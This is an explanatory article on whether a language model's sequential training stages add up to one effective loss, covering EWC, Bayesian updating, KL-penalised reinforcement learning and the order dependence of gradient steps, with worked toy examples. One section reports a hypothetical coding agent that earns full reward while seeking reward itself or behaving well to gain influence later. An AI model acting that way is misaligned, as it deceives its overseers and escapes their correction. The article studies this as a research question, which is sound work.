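# Whether sequential training stages combine into one effective loss

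## What would it mean for training stages to add up to one loss?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on its weights (or parameters), billions of numbers that training adjusts. For practical reasons, developers usually train a model in stages rather than in a single run on one body of data. Each stage has its own data and its own measure of error, and starts from the weights that the previous stage produced. The finished model might be the same as one trained on a single combined measure of error, or the sequence of stages might have effects that no combined measure captures.

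Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the data and intermediate weights for every stage (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Most of the training is pretraining, which uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens and has next-token prediction as its only task. It produces a base model, which continues text and does not answer questions. Given one quiz question, the base model may well produce another, since, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, that is what usually follows a quiz question in its data. Midtraining then uses 100 billion tokens to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. The next stage extends the model to long documents, using another 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on the model's size. After that, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO)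 trains it on pairs of better and worse responses, relative to a frozen model called the reference policy. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checker (often a simple program) scores the result, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable.

In practice, the stages overlap in the data they use. Olmo's midtraining data includes instructions and worked reasoning like those used in post-training. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026), a fifth of the midtraining mix is replay, meaning data reused from an earlier stage.

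### Losses, steps and forgetting

A loss is a function that takes the weights and returns one number, which is lower when the model does better on the stage's data. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the SFT loss as the average of −log π(y | x) over example prompts x and responses y, where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. Pretraining has the same form, with running text in place of prompts and responses. Reinforcement learning maximises an average reward r(x, y), usually minus a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of the reference policy. The negative of this objective is also a loss, but an unusual one, because the responses y come from the model itself and change as it changes.

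The gradient of a loss L lists its slope with respect to each weight. A gradient step moves the weights a short way downhill: new θ = θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights and η, the learning rate, scales the step. A training stage is a long run of these steps, each using a small batch of data.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes curvature, or how the slope changes as the weights move. A step on one loss moves the weights and so changes the slope of the other loss for the next step, which makes the result depend on the order of even small steps. In neural networks, the loss has no curvature in many directions because different weights can compute the same function. The best settings therefore form a curve or surface along which the loss is constant, as *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains.

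Sequential training reduces one stage's loss, then the next, without returning to earlier data. Joint training uses all the data at once and minimises a weighted sum w₁L₁ + … + wₖLₖ of the stage losses. An effective loss for a sequence of stages is a single function that, if minimised, would give the same model as the sequence.

Continual learning studies models that learn tasks one after another, and it treats good performance on all the tasks together as the ideal. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the learner's goal as fitting the current task while keeping the summed loss over all tasks so far low, even though the earlier data is no longer fully available. Plain sequential training is not guaranteed to meet this goal. The failure is usually called catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses performance on earlier tasks while training on a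 new one.

Forgetting in ordinary training pipelines is usually not severe enough to be called "catastrophic". *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compared almost 30 post-trained models with the checkpoints they started from. It counted the questions that went from right to wrong and subtracted the number expected from lucky guessing. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, far less than the continual-learning literature had suggested, with some spikes in questions about culture and general knowledge. Some of this forgetting may be a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has. But a model can still answer the same questions correctly after its behavior has changed in other ways, so low forgetting does not show that the stages add up to one loss.

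### Four claims that sound alike

"The stages add up to one loss" can mean at least four things.

1. Some function has the final model as its minimum.
2. The final model minimises a weighted sum of the stage losses, with every weight positive.
3. The order of the stages makes no difference to the final weights or, more modestly, to the final behaviour. This is order-invariance.
4. Models that went through the same stages in different orders also respond alike to further training.

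Claim 1 is always true but uninformative. However the model was trained, the squared distance from the final weights has its minimum at the final model, and we can't write that function down without already having the model.

Claim 2 is substantive because it ties the function to losses that developers used. How much it rules out depends on the shape of those losses. With k stages, there are only k − 1 ratios of weights to choose, so if each choice had a single minimum, the claim would rule out nearly every point in a space of billions of dimensions. If the losses have flat directions, each weighting has a great many minima and the claim rules out fewer models. Real stages also stop before reaching a minimum, so for a real model "minimises" has to mean something like "gets the loss about as low as joint training would".

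Either of claims 2 and 3 can hold without the other. Suppose one stage pulls a single model weight towards 0 and another pulls it towards 1, each closing half the remaining distance. Starting from 0.5, the weight ends at 0.625 if the pull towards 0 comes first and at 0.375 if it comes second. If the losses are squared distances from the targets, each endpoint minimises a positive weighted sum of the two losses, with coefficients for the 0 and 1 losses in the ratio 3:5 for the first order and 5:3 for the second. An effective loss therefore exists for each order, but order still matters because it sets the ratio. Now suppose each stage adjusts a separate model weight and stops nine tenths of the way to its target. Both orders give the same model, but that model doesn't minimise any positive weighted sum of the losses, because every such sum has its minimum where both weights reach their targets.

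Claim 4 follows from claim 3 if the weights are identical, but it can fail if only the behaviour is identical. Suppose a model only multiplies its input by the product of two weights, u and v. The settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) then behave identically. One gradient step on the loss ½(uv)², with a learning rate of 0.1, reduces the product from 1 to 0.81 if the weights start at (1, 1), and to 0.585 if they start at (2, ½).

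Something like this happens in language models. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the influence of chosen data. They point out that its usual goal rests on the unstated assumption that a model's behaviour depends only on which data it was trained on, not on the order. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets, varied only the position of the safety data, and then ran identical unlearning on all of them. The models diverged within a few updates, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems varied by over 20% across orders. That counts against claim 4. However, the models may well have behaved differently before the unlearning began, so this is not a clear case of models that behave identically and then diverge under the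 same further training.

Developers also run into a version of the problem without reordering stages. Singhal and colleagues report that very long SFT stages can reduce how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning. A stage can therefore change how ready the model is to learn from the next one, and a score taken between the two may not show this.

Claims 2, 3 and 4 can each be false, and the sections that follow test them.

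### What hangs on the answer

Much reasoning about how AI systems will behave has the form "developers trained the model on X, so it pursues X". *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is a careful example. It describes a hypothetical coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model, and analyzes which motivations that reward would strengthen. For a single stage of reinforcement learning, X can be the reward, but it is much less obvious what X should be for a model trained in six stages.

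If claim 2 holds, X is the weighted sum, and one can reason as though training had a single purpose. If it fails, people are likely to pick whichever stage seems most relevant and treat that as X. For example, Anthropic, the developer of Claude Fable 5.1, describes the model's post-training as aimed at an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in its constitution, a document describing the character the company intends. The inference "trained on the constitution, so it pursues those values" may turn out to predict behaviour decently, but it leaves pretraining out of X.

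Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, the stages do different jobs, and a weighted sum of their losses, even if one exists, would be a poor guide to what happened in training.

The order of training matters more directly for safety work. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. If path dependence is low, one can ignore the history and ask only which solutions training favours overall. If it is high, checks and corrections made early in training are more likely to last to the end, but two laboratories with slightly different procedures may get models that generalise differently. The post mostly leaves open which is the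 case. In the comments, one reader bets on "basically no path dependence" for most architectures of the time, while another cites scaling experiments as evidence that there is plenty.

### One loss would still leave dispositions open

These predictions are about a model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do across inputs, including inputs it was not trained on. A loss measures what the model does only on the inputs in its data. Levine notes that a large network has astronomically many settings that fit its training examples perfectly and "disagree wildly everywhere else". In his example, small networks learn the multiplication table of a finite group (a set with a rule for combining any two elements), and the internal algorithm a network learns varies with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run.

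The same gap exists for goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that if the training environment is ambiguous between two goals, the agent may become competent but pursue the wrong one. In the coding-agent example, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* finds three kinds of agent that can all earn the maximum reward. One seeks reward itself, another behaves well to gain influence later, and the third has a mix of narrow motives. We could not tell them apart just by knowing the exact loss, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

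Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and in most cases then trained them on a second object. To measure the agents' dispositions, they put each one into mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. The training objective did not determine these choices, but a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents still favoured features of the first-stage goal after the second stage. They were small image-reading networks, very different from language models, but the result shows how training history can shape behaviour that the loss does not specify.

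The evidence is also harder to interpret because a loss doesn't fully determine how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) observes that training shapes behaviour fairly reliably on familiar kinds of input, but that researchers have repeatedly been surprised by behaviour on other kinds. Such a surprise may come from the order of the stages, or it may come from what the loss leaves undetermined, in which case it would have appeared under joint training too. To attribute it to order, an experiment has to show that reordering the stages changes the model more than changing the random seed does.

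### A two-parameter example

A model with two weights, θ1 and θ2, is enough to test most of this by hand. Both weights start at 0. There are two stages:

- loss A = ½(θ1 − 1)²
- loss B = ½(θ1 + θ2)²

Loss A is zero wherever θ1 = 1. Its Hessian has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the loss curves along θ1 and is flat along θ2. Loss B is zero wherever θ2 = −θ1, and all four entries of its Hessian are 1. The starting point has a loss of ½ on A and zero on B.

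Losses A and B each have a line of minima, where the loss is zero, and the two lines cross only at (1, −1). Neither loss can be negative, so a weighted sum aA + bB with positive a and b is zero only where both losses are zero. Every such sum therefore has the same single minimum, (1, −1). For this model, claim 2 depends only on whether training on the stages in sequence ends at that point.

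## Under what conditions do stages combine exactly?

Sequential training can match joint training exactly if each stage starts from a complete record of what the earlier stages established. In theory, two methods meet this condition. Bayesian updating passes on a probability distribution over the weights, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty passes on the output distribution of the previous stage's model. Plain gradient descent passes on only the current weights, with no information about how the earlier losses curve around them.

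### Bayesian updating

Bayesian inference spreads probability over all possible settings of the weights θ. It starts from a prior p(θ), which is the distribution before any data. The likelihood p(A | θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to dataset A. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, the distribution after seeing A:

p(θ | A) ∝ p(θ) · p(A | θ)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant", here whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. When dataset B arrives, the posterior from A serves as the new prior, and another multiplication gives

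p(θ | A, B) ∝ p(θ) · p(A | θ) · p(B | θ)

Multiplication doesn't depend on order, so B followed by A gives the same posterior. The derivation assumes that, given θ, A carries no further information about B.

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum. The term −log p(A | θ) is the pretraining or SFT loss on A, totalled over the examples instead of averaged. The most probable weights therefore minimise L_A + L_B − log p(θ). The last term comes from the prior and appears only once, however many stages there are. Apart from that term, claims 2 and 3 both hold. The amount of data fixes the coefficients in the sum, so a stage with ten times as many examples counts ten times as much.

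### Elastic weight consolidation

The posterior of a large network is a distribution over billions of dimensions, which is too large to store. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) proposed an approximation that takes little compute, called elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which replaces the loss on the old data with a penalty on changing the weights.

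Suppose training on A has reached a minimum θ_A. The slope of L_A is zero there, so close to that point the loss depends only on its curvature:

L_A(θ) ≈ L_A(θ_A) + ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀ H_A (θ − θ_A)

where H_A is the Hessian of L_A at θ_A. Putting this into L_A + L_B and dropping the constant leaves a loss that no longer needs dataset A:

L_B(θ) + ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀ H_A (θ − θ_A)

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, about 10¹⁸ of them for a model with a billion weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, and estimates it with the Fisher information F_i, which in practice is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to weight i. The loss for the second stage becomes

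L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

where λ sets how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that holds each weight near its old value and is stiffer for the weights that matter most to A.

If L_A is quadratic, the approximation is an equality, and the penalty with the full Hessian reproduces joint training. In the two-weight example, training on A from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0). The penalty is then ½(θ1 − 1)², which equals loss A, so the second stage minimises A + B and ends at (1, −1). In the other order, the model starts at a minimum of B, the full penalty is ½(θ1 + θ2)², and training on A with this penalty also ends at (1, −1).

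The stages may not combine exactly if the penalty keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian. Loss B stays the same when θ1 and θ2 change by opposite amounts, but the penalty only reflects this if it includes the off-diagonal entries of B's Hessian. Without them, the penalty is ½θ1² + ½θ2², and training on A ends at (½, 0), where neither loss is zero. The diagonal version therefore reaches the joint optimum when A comes first but not when B does.

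When a third task follows A and B, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest that the penalties for A and B could be kept separate or merged into one. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, points out that the weights for B were trained with A's penalty already in place. A penalty around those weights therefore already covers A, and a separate one around θ_A counts A's data twice. If the three losses are ½(θ − a)², ½(θ − b)² and ½(θ − c)², joint training ends at the average, (a + b + c)/3. EWC with separate penalties ends at a/2 + b/6 + c/3, which gives the first task three times the influence of the second. A single penalty around the latest weights, using the summed curvature, gives the average. Huszár adds that tuning λ separately for each task can hide this bias in experiments.

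In practice, EWC reduces forgetting considerably. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. Networks trained with plain gradient descent forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty of equal strength on every weight protected the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network retained the first task and learned the second. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. The total score stayed below 1 with plain gradient descent, whereas agents with EWC learned several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting on digit tasks, though the networks learned new tasks slightly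 less well.

None of this shows that EWC matches joint training, and two papers from 2026 give a reason it may fall well short. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, show that the Fisher estimate almost vanishes when the model is confident and correct. If the model gives the right class a probability of 0.99, the squared gradient with respect to that class's score is (0.99 − 1)² = 0.0001. The actual curvature is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, about a hundred times larger. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, uses a different derivation to reach a similar conclusion, that examples the model fits well barely contribute to the penalty, though later training can still make the model forget them.

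To fix this, Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the scores when computing the importance of each weight. This clearly beat standard EWC on image classification and on instruction tuning for models that take images and text. But the new penalty no longer approximates the curvature of the old loss, so there is no particular reason to expect it to reproduce joint training.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

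For a single prompt, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average is over responses y drawn from the model π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the sum over all responses of π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

To find the best π, define a candidate

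π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest only when π = π*. The unique optimum is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

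Now suppose that stage 1 starts from the model π0 and uses it as the reference, and stage 2 uses the result of stage 1 as its reference:

π1 ∝ π0 · exp(r1/β1)

π2 ∝ π1 · exp(r2/β2) ∝ π0 · exp(r1/β1 + r2/β2)

The exponents add, so running stage 2 first gives the same model. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives the same result for three stages of DPO, ordered from easy to hard, with the reference policy reset after each stage. The result holds for DPO because its optimum has the same form, with a reward that the preference pairs imply.

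Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Stage 1 rewards the second answer enough to double its weight relative to the others (r1/β1 = log 2). Stage 2 multiplies the relative weight of the third by six (r2/β2 = log 6).

| Training | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Stage 1 only | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Stage 1, then stage 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
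| Stage 2 only | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Stage 2, then stage 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Stage 1, then stage 2 with the original model as reference | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Both orders end at one third each. In the last row, stage 2 starts from the stage 1 model but measures departure from the original one. The result is the same as for stage 2 alone, because the starting weights do not affect the optimum. An earlier stage affects it only through the reference policy.

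When each stage does use the previous result, the sequence has a simple effective loss:

−E[r1/β1 + r2/β2] + KL(π ‖ π0)

The rewards add up, but the penalty appears only once, like the prior in the Bayesian case. Claim 2 therefore fails if read strictly, because the effective loss isn't quite a weighted sum of the stage losses. Joint training on both stage losses, each with its own penalty for leaving the original model, would add up the penalties as well as the rewards and so weaken the rewards' effect. With coefficients of 1/β1 and 1/β2, the example would end at about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and no other positive coefficients would give one third each. The stages are still order-invariant, and their effective loss is easy to write down.

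### What the KL result requires

The result depends on the type of penalty. *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) studies a family of penalties that includes the ordinary KL penalty. For the other members, the optimum contains products of scores from different rounds as well as their sum, so the stages don't simply add.

Some developers use no KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum then puts all the probability on whichever response has the highest reward. In the three-answer example, a fully optimised stage 2 without a penalty would always give the third answer, whatever stage 1 had done, and reversing the stages would always give the second. Developers of recent models, including GLM-4.5 and one in the Olmo series, dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026, *Gradient Regularization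 Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The KL argument gives no reason to expect order-invariance for those stages.

Each stage also has to reach its optimum. Ackermann and colleagues in effect tested this with a method that regularly resets the reference policy to the current model. If every round converged, i rounds with the same reward and a penalty of strength β would give the same model as a single round with strength β/i. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts, and used a stronger reward model to judge the summaries. No fixed penalty matched the resets. The model's summaries beat human-written ones 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a tuned fixed penalty. Keeping the original reference and weakening the penalty each round, which has the same theoretical optimum in each round as resetting, helped but did not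 match the resets.

Because the optimum is unique, these procedures can't all have reached it. Ackermann and colleagues think the resets guide training towards regions where small changes to the weights matter less and the reward model is more accurate. The two methods scored about the same on Qwen 2.5 1.5B (82.0% and 82.5%), so the gap isn't universal. The experiment shows that the formula can fail to predict where real training ends, but it doesn't measure an effect of order, because it repeats one reward instead of reordering two. In practice, reinforcement learning stages usually stop early and train the model on its own samples, which makes convergence even harder.

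The network must also be able to represent the optimum. Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no setting of the weights that produces π*. Each stage would then end at the closest distribution the network can produce, and the errors from two stages may depend on the order in which the stages run.

Finally, the record of earlier stages has to be exact. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) derives the same kind of sum for a long series of policies, each penalized for departing from the one before. If the scores are in tables or come from linear functions, a program can add them up. With neural networks, the exact version must keep every past network in memory and run them all at every step. Language-model developers usually keep one frozen reference policy instead, which is an exact record only if the earlier stages reached their optima.

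### Near-exact Bayesian inference in neural networks

In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) asked whether better inference would let a neural network learn in stages without forgetting. Earlier Bayesian methods used crude approximations to the posterior, such as an independent bell curve for each weight, and one of these methods barely beat plain gradient descent. Kessler and colleagues instead used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that draws from the true posterior if it runs for long enough.

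In a very small test problem, a network with ten hidden units had to separate circles from squares in five successive regions of a plane. When trained on all five tasks at once, the network classified every test point correctly, so weights that worked for all five tasks existed. It still forgot earlier tasks when it was trained on them in sequence, and did no noticeably better than with the cruder approximation.

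The weak point was the step between tasks, because sampling produces a collection of weight settings but the next stage needs a prior with a formula. Kessler and colleagues fitted a mixture of bell curves to the samples, but the mixture gave too little probability to regions of weight space that later tasks needed. Weights drawn from the mixture performed as well as the original samples on the current task, so a check at the end of the stage would not have detected the problem. They also tried a more flexible density model, but it was too unstable to use.

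This evidence comes from a toy network, and a more accurate density model might give better results. Still, the posterior of a large language model is far harder to summarise than that of a network with ten hidden units.

Kessler and colleagues also argue that a model can forget earlier tasks even with exact inference if it is too simple for its data. In their example, a model with a single parameter estimates the mean of noisy observations. The first task has 110 values around −1, and the second has 110 around 1. The estimate settles near −1 after the first task and ends near 0, which is wrong for both. With 20 values from the first task and 200 from the second, it would end at about 0.82.

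Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that, under their assumptions, an exact Bayesian learner never forgets, even if its model is wrong. They disagree with Kessler and colleagues mostly because the two groups define forgetting differently. For Kessler and colleagues, it means getting worse at an earlier task. Sanati and colleagues test whether a learner's predictions change, on average, when it trains on data sampled from those same predictions. Such data contains nothing new, so any average change means the learner has lost information. By that definition, moving from −1 to 0 isn't forgetting, because it is a justified response to new evidence.

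The two papers agree on the effect of order. Shuffling the 220 observations or using them all at once gives the same final estimate. That estimate is poor because one number can't fit both tasks. Joint training has the same problem, so stages that combine exactly can still produce a model that is bad at every task.

Sanati and colleagues also trained each of three learners to fit a straight line to the same four data points in different orders. The exact Bayesian learner ended with the same predictions every time. Gradient descent's predictions depended on the order, and so did those of an approximate Bayesian learner that used a diagonal approximation, ignoring the correlation between the line's slope and intercept. As in the EWC example, the diagonal approximation was enough to make order matter, even in a problem this small.

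Better approximations also face a theoretical limit. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, consider a learner that must meet some standard, such as a loss below a threshold, on every task so far. The learner can't know which tasks will come next, so keeping one good setting of the weights is not enough. It needs enough information to work out which of the settings that suit the old tasks also suit the new one. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, in general, this takes what they call perfect memory, and that finding a suitable setting is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They argue this explains why methods that store or recreate old data tend to beat methods like EWC that only penalise changes to the weights.

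These are worst-case results for arbitrary tasks, but the stages of a language model's training have a lot in common. Quadratic losses are a much easier special case, since one point and one Hessian are a complete record. It isn't known how many other exceptions there are. Sanati and colleagues could identify only two rules that are free of forgetting in their sense, exact Bayesian updating and never learning anything, and they leave open whether others exist.

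## Why do gradient updates depend on their order?

Order matters because a step on one loss changes the gradient that the next step follows. For small steps, a short formula gives the size of this effect.

### One step on each loss

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the starting weights θ, and H_A and H_B their Hessians there. A step on A moves the weights to θ − ηg_A. The step on B needs the gradient of L_B at this new point. The Hessian describes how a gradient changes over a short move, so

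g_B(θ − ηg_A) = g_B − ηH_B g_A + O(η²)

where O(η²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as η². Taking the second step with this gradient gives

θ_AB = θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A + O(η³)

and the same calculation with the labels swapped gives

θ_BA = θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B + O(η³)

The first-order parts are identical, so they cancel in the difference:

θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³)

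The vector b = H_B g_A − H_A g_B is called the Lie bracket, or commutator, of the two updates. Mathematicians have long used it to study operations whose result depends on their order. *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning* (Dherin, 2023) brought it into the theory of deep learning. Adding the weight changes from two separate fine-tunes omits second-order terms of the same kind.

In the two-weight example, loss A is ½(θ1 − 1)², loss B is ½(θ1 + θ2)², and both weights start at 0. At that point, g_A = (−1, 0) and g_B = (0, 0), so b = H_B g_A = (−1, −1). With η = 0.1, a step on A moves the weights to (0.1, 0), where the gradient of B is (0.1, 0.1), so a step on B then moves them to (0.09, −0.01). In the other order, the step on B leaves the weights at 0 and the step on A moves them to (0.1, 0). The first result minus the second is (−0.01, −0.01), which is exactly η²b. There are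 no η³ terms because the gradient of a quadratic loss changes at a constant rate.

Each loss also ends lower when its own step comes last. Loss A is 0.405 when step A comes last and 0.414 when it comes first, and loss B is 0.003 when step B comes last and 0.005 when it comes first.

### From steps to stages

Swapping two neighbouring steps shifts the result by only about η²b, and learning rates for language models are often far below 0.001, but these shifts add up over many steps. If each stage has k steps, turning "all of A, then all of B" into the reverse takes k² such swaps, so the total difference is about (kη)²b, as long as kη is small. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps therefore leaves this estimate unchanged.

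If the steps alternate (A, B, A, B and so on), reversing every pair takes only k swaps, and the difference is about kη²b. The table compares these schedules in the two-weight example, with ten steps on each loss and η = 0.1.

| Schedule | θ1 | θ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps on A, then ten on B | 0.361 | −0.291 |
| Ten steps on B, then ten on A | 0.651 | 0.000 |
| A and B alternating, A first | 0.480 | −0.248 |
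| A and B alternating, B first | 0.509 | −0.219 |
| Ten steps on A + B | 0.497 | −0.215 |

Reversing the stages changes each weight by 0.29, ten times as much as reversing the alternating pairs (0.029). Both alternating schedules also end close to joint training. The formula predicts differences of 1 and 0.1, which have the right ratio but are more than three times too large because kη = 1 isn't small. It's even less reliable for stages that run until their loss stops falling.

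The size of the brackets also depends on the make-up of the data. Brackets tend to be close to zero when two batches come from the same mixture. Dherin expects them to be large when the data changes abruptly, as it does between training stages.

*Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms based on Non-Commutative Maps* (2018) notes that, in the limit of very small steps, two training processes commute, meaning their order doesn't affect the result, if and only if their Lie bracket is zero everywhere. *Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) extends this to many kinds of data. If every pair commutes, the result depends only on how much training each kind gets, however the schedule mixes them. The paper takes catastrophic forgetting as evidence that real datasets don't meet this condition.

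Order matters even within a single stage, because the newest batch is always applied last. Near a minimum, each new batch moves the weights slightly towards its own optimum, so with a constant learning rate the weights keep moving. *How Iteration Composition Influences Convergence and Stability in Deep Learning* (Dherin, Avelin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a procedure that applies the batches in reverse order, newest first. Near a minimum, this procedure settles at a single point. Running it in full takes a lot of compute, because each new batch requires reapplying all the earlier ones.

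### When do two steps have an effective loss?

To first order in η, a gradient step on L_A followed by one on L_B ends at θ − η(g_A + g_B), and so does the reverse sequence. This is the same as one gradient step on the summed loss L_A + L_B, so order doesn't matter at this level of accuracy.

The second-order term for A then B is η²H_B g_A. It splits into two parts:

H_B g_A = ½∇(g_A · g_B) + ½b

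The first part is the same for both orders and is the gradient of a function, so an effective loss can include it. This loss is L_A + L_B − (η/2) g_A · g_B, which slightly favours weights where the two gradients point the same way. The second part, ½b, changes sign when the order is reversed.

An effective loss can absorb ½b as well only if b is the gradient of some function. The derivative matrix of a gradient is a Hessian, which is symmetric. Differentiating b gives a symmetric matrix involving third derivatives of the losses, plus H_B H_A − H_A H_B. This difference changes sign when transposed, so the whole matrix is symmetric only if H_B H_A = H_A H_B. To second order, then, A followed by B is a gradient step on a single function only if the two Hessians commute, which means that the two losses curve along the same set of perpendicular directions. There is no general reason to expect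 this of two different datasets.

In the two-weight example, the Hessians don't commute. The bracket at a general point is b = (−(θ2 + 1), θ1 − 1), which is the displacement from the shared minimum (1, −1) turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, so it circulates around the minimum. No function has b as its gradient, because its value would have to increase all the way around a circle centred on the minimum and still return to where it started.

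b can be nonzero even when the Hessians commute. In the earlier example, one stage pulls a single weight halfway to 0 and the other pulls it halfway to 1. Both Hessians equal 1, so they commute, but b = θ − (θ − 1) = 1. With η = ½, the predicted difference is ¼, which matches the endpoints of 0.625 and 0.375. A constant b is the gradient of a linear function, so each order has an effective loss, but the two losses differ. Rukhovich and colleagues derive the general result for quadratic losses: when the Hessians commute but the minima differ, reversing the stages shifts the result by a vector that doesn't depend on where training started.

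### Three stages can produce a rotation

When the stages have quadratic losses with a shared minimum θ*, linear algebra gives exact results for stages of any length. Let x = θ − θ* be the displacement from the minimum. A gradient step on a loss with Hessian H multiplies x by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and η is the learning rate, so a stage of k steps multiplies it by S = (I − ηH)^k. This matrix is symmetric, so it scales x along perpendicular axes by factors equal to its eigenvalues. If the loss curves upward in every direction and the learning rate is small enough, these eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1.

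The aim is to find one loss that reproduces the whole sequence from every starting point.

Two stages always pass this test if the single loss may use a different metric. A metric is a rule for measuring distance between weight settings, and it determines which direction counts as steepest. In practice, changing it means multiplying every gradient by a fixed symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. Running S1 and then S2 gives

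S2·S1·x = x − S2·(S2⁻¹ − S1)·x

The right-hand side is one step of descent on the quadratic ½xᵀ(S2⁻¹ − S1)x, with the gradient multiplied by S2. The reverse order gives a step on ½xᵀ(S1⁻¹ − S2)x, with the gradient multiplied by S1. So each order has an effective loss with its minimum at θ*, but the loss and the metric both depend on the order. This is consistent with the result about commuting Hessians, which assumed the ordinary metric.

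Three stages can fail the test in every fixed metric. Any invertible matrix can be written as R·P, where R is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and P is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. This is the polar decomposition. Writing S1·S2 = R·P and rearranging gives

R = S1·S2·P⁻¹

P⁻¹ is symmetric and positive, but it stretches some directions. Multiplying it by a small enough number c gives S3 = cP⁻¹, which shrinks every direction, so S3 is a valid training stage. Running S3, then S2, then S1 multiplies the displacement by cR, which shrinks and rotates it.

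For example, let S1 and S2 both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, with the axes of one turned 45 degrees from those of the other. In coordinates,

- S1 has rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.1)
- S2 has rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5)
- S1·S2 has rows (0.45, 0.36) and (0.04, 0.05)

The polar decomposition of S1·S2 contains a rotation of about 33 degrees. With c = 0.01, S3 has eigenvalues of about 0.72 and 0.02. Together, the three stages shrink the weights' displacement from the minimum to a hundredth of its original length and rotate it by about 33 degrees.

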